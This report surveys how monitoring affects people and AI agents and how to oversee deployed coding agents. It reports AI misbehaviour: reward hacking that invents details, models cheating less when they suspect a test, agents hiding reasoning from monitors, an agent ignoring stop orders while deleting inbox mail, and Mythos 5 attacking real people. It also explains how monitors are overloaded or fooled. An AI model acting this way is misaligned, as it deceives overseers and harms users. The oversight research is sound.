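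The consequence can be informal. In the six-country trials, villagers who learned that a neighbour was taking too much could complain to him or think less of him. Participants in Goeschl and colleagues' online groups would never meet, so they had little reason to fear disapproval. The online result may therefore understate the effect of visibility alone among people who must keep living together.

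Whether the extra effort is worth having depends on how much of the job's value the checks cover, as in the earlier example of checkable and uncheckable work. Herz and Zihlmann cite field studies in which monitoring reduced theft by employees and raised performance on tasks with a single dimension. In their own study and in Belot and Schröder's, the losses came in parts of the job that the checks did not cover. These findings fit the theory, which is well supported, but the evidence is only indirect because none of these studies directly varied the share of checkable work.

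The evidence that personal ties matter is weaker. Only Dickinson and Villeval varied them, and their familiar partners had talked, sat side by side and stayed together for ten rounds, so we can't tell which of the three mattered. The effect also appeared only when the principal profited. A stake in the outcome may matter as much as familiarity, but the two would be hard to separate in practice because very few shop owners or managers lack a stake.

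Goeschl and colleagues found little difference in contributions between central and peer monitoring. The contrast between the Colombian villages and the six-country trials suggests that who does the monitoring might matter more outside the laboratory, but those studies also differ in their penalties, length and almost everything else. Kala and Lyons's randomised comparison and the experiments on legitimate control described earlier provide better evidence that it matters how the overseer explains the checks.

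The studies also started from very different levels of monitoring. The Magdeburg students went from no checks to some, whereas the Chinese car workers already had 11 visits a week before a twelfth was added. Workers may see a first check as a sign of distrust but find a twelfth only tiresome, which would make the two results compatible. However, no experiment has followed the same kind of worker across the whole range. Dickinson and Villeval's data cover audit rates from zero to 100%, but the principals chose those rates, and the task had no unchecked part in which workers could show resentment. It is therefore still unknown whether effort in real jobs follows an inverted U.

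## Do AI agents respond to monitoring as people do?

People respond to monitoring because they want to keep their pay, resent distrust or hope for a partner's future cooperation. An AI agent may have none of these motives and still behave as if it did, because its language model learned from human writing and its developers then trained it further with rewards. Results from factories and villages therefore can't show how AI agents will respond. It helps to ask what each mechanism requires and whether AI agents have it.

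### What each mechanism requires

Deterrence works only if an agent's choices depend on later consequences. An AI agent might reason about a penalty described in its instructions, much as Becker's passenger weighs a fine. Or its developers may have penalised some behaviour during training, which makes that behaviour rarer even if the agent never thinks about penalties. An agent trained this way might not react if its overseer later checked more or less often.

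An experimenter can test whether an agent weighs consequences by changing the chance of a check and the size of the fine in opposite directions. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by cheating. The experimenter first tells it that there is a 25% chance of a check and a fine of 20 points, then a 10% chance and a fine of 200. The expected fine rises from 5 points to 20, so an agent that weighs consequences should stop cheating even though checks are rarer. An agent that reacts only to the mention of checks would have no reason to cheat less.

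False alarms do harm whenever another agent, a human overseer or a simple program reacts to them. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of an honest agent's actions and every flag halts the task, the agent will complete 200 actions without interruption only about 13% of the time, whatever its motives.

An experimenter could test whether agents themselves overreact by falsifying a known share of the reports they receive. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) uses this kind of design. Its agents play a stag hunt, in which cooperation benefits them only if enough of them cooperate, and they see public reports of one another's choices. The experiment varies how many agents are corrupted. Releasing the same reports in batches would test Abreu and colleagues' argument about timing.

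Monitoring can crowd out cooperation in people because they resent it, feel distrusted or learn something about others from the check. Nobody knows whether a language model can feel resentment, but it could behave resentfully without feeling anything. Human writing includes many stories of employees who do the bare minimum once their boss starts tracking their time, and a model might imitate them. Training could also produce similar behavior by accident. If checked tasks rewarded only what the check covered, the agent might learn to neglect everything else whenever its instructions mentioned a check.

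The Magdeburg coin experiment suggests a way to test whether checking an AI agent's work on one task worsens its work on another. An experimenter could announce a check with a trivial penalty on the first task and measure the agent's work on the second, which is unchecked. If the unchecked work got worse, the penalty could hardly be the reason. Varying the wording of the announcement would help identify the cause. A model that imitates offended employees should react more strongly to being accused of laziness than to a neutral notice that a program logs a random sample of its work.

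Related studies do not provide this test. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models choosing between contracts favoured enforceable incentives over arrangements based on trust. The models in that work acted as employers, so it does not show how they react to being monitored. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) studies how stronger or weaker verification affects a long-lived AI agent, but does not model how the agent might respond strategically to the verification policy. It measures behaviour and does not claim that the agent feels loyalty.

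### Language models in social dilemmas

Monitoring cannot increase cooperation in an agent that already cooperates every time, and it may not affect one that never cooperates, because that agent may not be responding to incentives at all. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with data on people, who cooperate 20% to 50% of the time in prisoner's dilemma studies. Every model either cooperated far more often than people do or never cooperated.

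*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines whether language models respond to their circumstances or follow fixed habits. In its game, players pay into a shared pool over several rounds, and if the pool misses its target, they all lose their savings with probability p. An agent whose choices depend on consequences should generally contribute more as p rises from a negligible level.

Sanctions by other players test deterrence more directly, and the results so far are discouraging. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players each received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decided how many to put into a common pot. In one version, they could then pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, whereas contributions by language models of several sizes fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

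This does not prove that the models were indifferent to punishment, because some of it fell on the wrong players. Punishment deters defection only if defectors can expect more of it than cooperators, but some agents punished the most conspicuous contributor in the first round, before there was any history to respond to. The agents also showed almost no tendency to punish others after being punished. If that holds in other games, a mistaken punishment might be less likely to set off repeated retaliation among language models than among tit-for-tat players.

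In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models played a public goods game in which they chose between groups with and without sanctions, and reasoning models cooperated less than other models. Reasoning could make an agent more responsive to a credible penalty, but also better at noticing when free riding would earn it more. Monitoring may therefore affect two models differently even if they cooperate equally often without it.

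*The Memory Curse* (2026) comes closer to varying the amount of monitoring. It tested models in four social dilemmas at nine history lengths, from no visible history to 80. The results below are from models that chose without reasoning first. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-12B come from the same dilemma, and those for Llama-4-Scout come from a different one.

| History length | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-4-Scout |
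|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| 3 | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 5 | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 59% | 100% | 5% |
| 20 | 71% | 100% | 1% |
| 40 | 31% | 100% | 0% |
| 80 | 25% | 100% | 67% |

GPT-OSS-20B cooperated most when it saw only a little history, which resembles an inverted U. But a longer history adds more than information about other players, since it also lengthens the prompt and can remind an agent of its own past moves. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate jumped from 1% to 99% and then fell to 0%, which looks more like sensitivity to the form of the prompt than a response to information. Its 67% rate at the longest setting is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 47 points, which suggests nearly full cooperation in two runs and almost none in the other.

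Agents can also learn about one another through reputation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), an agent can pay a cost c to give another agent a benefit b, and recipients publicly gossip about how others treated them. The paper proves that such gossip can sustain cooperation in equilibrium if δ is at least c/b. To see why, suppose that each agent gives and receives once a round. An agent that refuses to give saves c now but loses b − c in every later round once others hear about it. Refusing does not pay if

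(b − c) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ c, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, δ must be at least 0.25. If gossip exposed only half the refusals, δ would have to be at least 0.4. Better reporting therefore helps agents cooperate if they respond to later consequences, as the deterrence view predicts. An agent with fixed habits would behave the same way whether or not δ met the threshold.

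None of these experiments tests several different probabilities of a check while language models play a social dilemma. So they cannot show whether cooperation rises steadily with monitoring, levels off, or rises and then falls.

Experimenters who fill this gap will need to vary the wording as well as the audit rate. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) shows how to vary the wording in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets nothing. The payoffs stay fixed while the agents' personas, the description of the game and the format of their memory change, with 30 simulations per condition. If such changes affected cooperation as much as a higher audit rate did, the effect of the audit rate would be hard to attribute to deterrence.

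### Audits during training

One experiment does vary the audit rate, but during model training rather than in a social dilemma. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. The model being trained can learn to raise its score without improving its answers. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with one such reward model learned to invent details about nonexistent books, laws and companies on at least 97% of test questions.

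Wang and colleagues then audited a random share of the answers. An audited answer received a score from two larger, more accurate reward models, minus a fine if its original score had been much too high. They raised the fine as audits became rarer so that the expected fine stayed the same. The table shows how often other models preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training.

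| Chance of an audit | Size of the fine | Judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, although Becker's calculation implies that all three audit schemes should deter equally well. The training process could explain the difference without any attitude to risk. Each training step used 512 answers, so a 2% audit rate covered about ten of them and a 20% rate covered about a hundred. With rare audits, one or two heavily fined answers could dominate a step and push the model in an erratic direction.

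More audits also gave the model more accurate scores to learn from, even without fines. With a 5% audit rate and no fines, judges preferred the trained model 68.0% of the time. At that rate, more accurate scores therefore account for about 1.4 points of the improvement and fines for about 2.8.

These results support the idea that deterrence can work through training, and the small gain from raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% suggests that occasional audits may achieve most of the benefit. However, each audit scheme had only three training runs, and the models were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The fine also shrank as audits became more frequent, so the experiment did not test the effect of more audits at a constant fine.

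*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the inspection game to two AI models, a "solver" and an "auditor", that learn together. As with the train passengers, the solver's conduct in equilibrium depends only on the auditor's payoffs. A developer who wants the solver to behave better may therefore need to reduce the effort auditing takes or reward the auditor more for catching mistakes.

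### When a model expects a test

The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour that occurs because they know they are being observed. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) proposes a synthetic version for language models, in which behaviour shifts when a prompt describes the model as observed. This could happen without the model having feelings about observation, if it learned in training that certain kinds of behaviour are rewarded in situations that look like tests.

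Current models often recognise such situations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran on models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the same figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluator was reading its reasoning.

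A model that considers that it might be in a test may still behave exactly as it would otherwise, but the test provides few cases for comparison. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test and considers that it might be a test in 960 of them. If this suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than 0.3% of such situations. If the suspicion does affect its behaviour, only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they are compatible with misbehaviour in up to 7% of cases. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs without writing it down.

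The train passenger example shows how misleading inspection records could become. Suppose an inspector checks 250 of the passenger's 1,000 trips, and he recognises her in advance on 225 of those 250. He buys a ticket on those 225 trips. On the other 775, the chance of a check is only about 3%, far below the 20% needed to deter him, so he cheats. She therefore finds him cheating in 10% of her checks, although he cheats on 77.5% of his trips.

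There is some evidence that this kind of recognition can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who announced the test to Fable 5.2 would have seen about a fifth as much cheating as one who didn't.

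peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single, conspicuously artificial task. The line mentioned no penalty, so the drop is not clear evidence of deterrence. The model might have inferred that cheating would have consequences, or it might have imitated what a well-behaved model does in a test. Changing the announced penalty while keeping the rest of the prompt the same would help to separate these explanations.

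Anthropic's audits suggest that test awareness affects some of Mythos 5.2's choices. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema notes that Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed behaviour or in which direction. An affected choice could be a decision to cheat less, to ask for confirmation or to take the task less seriously.

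To measure how expecting a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers need to change that expectation without changing the task. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this by steering three openly available models towards or away from treating a situation as a test. The effect on safety-related behaviour differed between models, so a correction that works for one may be wrong for another. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also tested how well four models could distinguish evaluation from deployment when acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. A model that cannot make this distinction is less able to behave differently when it is being evaluated.

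Expecting a test can also make conduct worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

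A model's good conduct in tests may depend on its belief that someone is watching, but its bad conduct is evidence of a problem even if it thought nobody real would suffer, because it could make the same mistake after deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in tests as important evidence whether or not the model suspects a simulation.

Telling agents about a monitor may also reduce how much of their reasoning it can read. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that help monitors catch misconduct are weakening.

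### When agents have to check one another

AI agents that work in teams both monitor and are monitored. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that teams often acted less safely than a single agent using the same model, partly because their members checked less. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on two programming tasks and a set of consulting tasks.

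In one programming task, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the cost target.

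The other programming task was to recommend 50 news articles. The agents were supposed to keep misinformation to at most 5% of the list and attract at least 5 million views. The views target was impossible to meet because the 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views in total. Of those articles, 72% were misinformation, so the agents also had to give up views to reduce the misinformation in the list.

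In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project-manager agent divided it among eight coder agents that could not contact one another. The safety score for sepsis is the share of cases caught, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The teams' scores were lower than the single agent's by the following amounts.

| Model | Sepsis, shortfall in points | News, shortfall in points |
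|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest shortfall on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted how a team would behave from tests of a single agent, or from the team's performance on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each group member leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task with Mythos Preview, teams tested less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix harm they had noticed. Some agents passed the problem to a colleague, argued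 that it didn't need fixing or ignored it. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, so keeping to their own assignments can be sensible, but it left no agent responsible for the whole program.

Averaged across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team. Accounting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced this difference to 4 points, but on the news task it reduced a 12-point difference only to 10. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random, but not the agents' testing and fixing, so these behaviours may not have caused all of the difference they appear to explain.

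Adding reviewers did not reliably solve the problem. In some teams, a separate agent, another coder or the project manager had to approve a coder's work before that coder could finish. Even instructions to consider the whole system's safety did not make review reliable. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not eliminate the gap either.

Some other changes worked better. A safety lead was one coder whose job was to make the whole system safe and who could change anyone's files. A safety document was a statement of safety requirements that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. The average gains over the basic team were:

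| Arrangement | Sepsis, gain in points | News, gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Naming a safety lead was enough for teams to match a single agent, on average, on the sepsis task, but it had no clear effect on the news task unless the team also had a safety document. The gain from group chat on the sepsis task could be due to chance. The document seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since it did not lead them to test more or notice more harm.

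The consulting tasks gave similar results for Opus 4.1. Teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote proposals for ten clients, some with harmless requests and others who wanted help with matters such as evading sanctions. The teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, and this gap was clearest for Opus 4.1. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised its score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Most of the other models had smaller gaps to begin with.

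These findings show that extra monitoring can fail even without false alarms or resentment. The agents shared a goal and faced no penalties, so the tasks were not social dilemmas, and deterrence had no obvious role. Unlike an ordinary reviewer, the safety lead was responsible for the whole result and had the power to change it. Srinivasan and colleagues did not vary those two features separately, so it is unclear whether responsibility alone would have been enough. They also tested only Claude models, and in both programming tasks a higher safety score meant giving up savings or views that the agents were instructed to pursue.

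## How closely should deployed AI agents be overseen?

A company that deploys an AI agent has to decide how much of its work to check, even though nobody can yet predict how the agent will respond. More checks may prevent more harm, but they take up staff time, keep the agent waiting and sometimes stop harmless work. The company should therefore choose the level of oversight, m, that gives the highest value of

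h × S(m) − r × N(m) − w × T(m) − f × B(m).

S(m) is the number of harmful actions oversight prevents in a day, and h is the average damage each would have done. N(m) is the number of actions staff review, and r is the cost of a review. T(m) is the number of hours the agent waits for decisions, and w is the cost of an hour's delay. B(m) is the number of harmless actions oversight blocks, and f is the cost of blocking one.

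The damage h should include harm to outsiders, such as customers whose data the agent leaks. A company that counts only its own losses will choose too little oversight.

When an agent could cause severe harm, having a human check nearly everything it does seems best if the reviewer never tires, runs out of time or makes a mistake. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested an automated guard on 125 commands that a coding agent might run, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The paper set the penalty for stopping a harmless command at 1 and the penalty for allowing the most dangerous kind at 50. With those values, and assuming such a reviewer, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost every command to a human.

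### When reviewers are the bottleneck

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Software flags suspicious actions, and staff can properly review 100 flags a day, which they pick at random. They judge every action they review correctly, and flagged actions that they don't reach go ahead. The software has four settings:

| Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Flags per day | Share of flags reviewed | Harmful actions stopped |
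|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1% | 14 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 75% | 0.5% | 57 | 100% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 2% | 209 | 48% | 4.3 |
| 98% | 10% | 1,009 | 10% | 1.0 |

At the 90% setting, the software flags 9 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones. Staff reach 100 of the 209 flags, so they stop about 4.3 harmful actions (9 × 100/209). At the 98% setting, the software flags almost every harmful action, but staff reach only a tenth of the flags. The number of harmful actions stopped follows an inverted U even without fatigue or resentment.

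Moving from the 40% setting to the 75% setting stops 3.5 more harmful actions and adds about 43 reviews. This is worthwhile if preventing one harmful action matters more than avoiding about 12 reviews and the delay they cause. With the current number of reviewers, moving on to the 90% setting is a mistake however severe the harm is, because it prevents less harm than the 75% setting. The 90% setting becomes the best of the four once there are enough reviewers to handle about 175 flags a day, and the 98% setting becomes the best once there are enough to handle about 930.

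The company could instead block every flagged action that staff don't review. At the 98% setting, this would stop 9.8 harmful actions a day, but it would also block about 900 harmless ones.

Delays become a problem even before reviewers reach full capacity. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that every minute spent checking one output holds up all the tasks behind it. Suppose one reviewer works an eight-hour day, flags arrive at random, and reviews vary in length but average 4.8 minutes. A standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of 4.8/(1 − u) minutes, including the review itself, where u is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. The wait is about 11 minutes with 57 flags a day, 48 minutes with 90, and eight hours with 99.

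Overloaded staff may also rush through flags rather than leave them unread. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that patent examiners who get fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to 20%. When that limit was 50 reviews, the fewest dangerous commands got through if the guard sent 72% of commands for review: 22% got through, compared with 39% when the guard sent everything. When the limit was 10 or 25, the best rate was 64%.

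Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the inverted U follows largely from the assumption. The best rates also don't apply to ordinary work, because two-thirds of his commands were dangerous or needed approval, whereas only one action in a thousand is harmful in the example above.

### Ranking flags and automating reviews

Staff would stop more harmful actions if they reviewed the riskiest flags first. Suppose the software gives every action a risk score, and the four settings are four cutoffs on that score. At the 90% setting, staff would start with the 57 flags that the 75% setting also produces, which include 7.5 harmful actions. The remaining 151 flags include another 1.5 harmful actions, and staff would have time to review 43 of those flags, so they would stop about 0.4 more. Staff would then stop 4.0, 7.5, 7.9 and 7.9 harmful actions at the four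 settings, so the number stopped would level off instead of following an inverted U.

Ranking depends on a score that identifies the worst actions. Staff also can't know in the morning whether a riskier action will be flagged in the afternoon, so they must either make the agent wait or guess how risky an action must be to deserve review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which sending selected actions to people caught about 15% more of the bad ones than spreading the same effort over all actions, when 1% of harmless actions raised false alarms. The gain might differ at another false-alarm rate.

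Automated review can reduce the number of flags that people see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A quick filter blocks anything doubtful, then a slower model reconsiders what it blocked. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%. But in a set of real cases where the agent had done more than its user wanted, it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

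At these rates, the quick filter alone would send the staff in the example about 860 flags a day, and they would stop only 1.1 harmful actions. With both stages, they would get 48 flags and stop 8.3 harmful actions, even though the two stages together miss more than the filter alone. The 17% figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

### How people answer permission requests

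Many coding agents ask their users to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to refuse. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because it is unsafe.

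Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic planted a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with fatigue.

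People blocked only six commands that the automated reviewer allowed. If a person and the automated reviewer had both needed to approve every command, they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, barely more than the automated reviewer stopped alone. If the staff in the earlier example were as inattentive as these testers, they would stop about one harmful action a day at the 75% setting instead of 7.5.

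The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts people less. Its other comparison covers sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

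People do better in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

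The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by about 20 percentage points, than those who reviewed each action. Most chose "ask me" for nearly every rule and then said yes when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules. Fewer requests therefore don't guarantee better decisions. The participants who reviewed each action had only 18 to review, so they had little time to get tired.

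People also miss problems for reasons other than fatigue. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected a coding agent's output, but often did not run the check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident when they missed the defects as when they found them. Approval requests can also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not make the action's effect clear.

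### Less approval, more interruption

People who use agents more often approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.)

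This could mean that experienced users replace routine approval with active supervision, but some interruptions aren't safety checks. Users stepped in to add missing information or correct the agent in 32% of cases, and because it was slow or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance, and those who disliked the product may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

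In its later article, Anthropic reports that users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks turned off. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A company that demands too many approvals may therefore end up with less oversight.

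Developers have responded by automating most approvals. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can change only certain files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside it. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have sent the user all 720 requests.

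Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In Claude Code, the agent usually looks for another approach when the reviewer blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

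Trębacz and colleagues warn that their automated reviewer can be misled and does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that users may also have little say over what the reviewer allows.

### The case for watching nearly everything

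Random audits deter people because a penalty may follow, so checking a few actions can improve many. Audits don't deter an AI agent that doesn't weigh penalties, so checking 1% of its actions would stop about 1% of the harm. If one action in a million could destroy a company's records, the company would want to have every action checked before it happened.

Agents also act quickly. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and ignored her instructions to stop. A person who reads a report the next morning can't prevent that kind of damage.

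Monitoring an agent's every action need not take much human time, because software can record the actions and an automated reviewer can check them. The automated reviewer works as well late in a session as at the start. In Anthropic's test, its block rate stayed flat over a session while human reviewers' fell. A complete record also lets investigators connect actions that look harmless separately, such as reading a password in the morning and using it on another system in the afternoon.

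### The case for selective checks

Limited human attention is the main obstacle to close oversight. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), someone who approves an agent's actions has to judge each step as an expert would, keep track of a long plan and foresee side effects, all while trying to get their own work done. Someone who does this hundreds of times a day will probably do it badly.

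In Turan's simulation, an attacker exploits the reviewer's limited capacity by hiding one malicious command among harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine commands to a reviewer who can handle 25, the attack succeeds 40% of the time with 50 harmless commands. If the guard sends 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks on real reviewers.

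False alarms also waste time, especially in long tasks if each one halts the work. Anthropic's system instead lets the agent try another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. This means the company can use a stricter reviewer than it could if a person had to handle each block.

Privacy is a reason to limit recording itself. A full record of an office agent's work may contain private messages, medical details and passwords. Anyone who gains access to the record can misuse this information, and employees may object to their work being recorded without their consent.

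### Recording everything and interrupting seldom

Most of these arguments are compatible if we distinguish recording an agent's actions from interrupting them. The arguments for complete coverage mainly support recording every action and having software check it. Oversight takes up people's attention and delays work mainly when the agent has to stop and ask a person. A company can therefore record everything that privacy allows and interrupt the agent only when waiting for a later review would be dangerous.

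The clearest cases are actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, the agent in the example would take 80 irreversible actions a day. Staff could review all of them and still have time for 20 others. However, an AI model made the estimate by reading individual actions, and nearly half of those actions involved software. An agent that answers customers' emails would take far more irreversible actions.

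Some products already work similarly. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company lets its own coding agents reach expected internet addresses freely but requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

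A record is useful only if it shows what the agent did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a short summary can hide the decisive step, and that the system that acted may also write the justification for its action. Anthropic's automated reviewer avoids part of this problem because it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, so the agent can't use commentary to persuade it to approve an action.

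Recording everything also doesn't remove the work of checking. Somebody still has to read enough of the record to find mistakes and repair them.

### What Article 14 requires

European law sets a minimum standard of oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, with latest amendments). The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the law sets no fixed rate of checking.

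The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override its decisions and stop it safely. The system must come with whatever they need to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. For other systems, a company could probably comply by recording everything and interrupting rarely, as long as its overseers could step in when needed. If tired staff approved every action automatically,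 the company would meet the wording of some of these requirements, but the oversight would hardly be effective.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support. The companies must also keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

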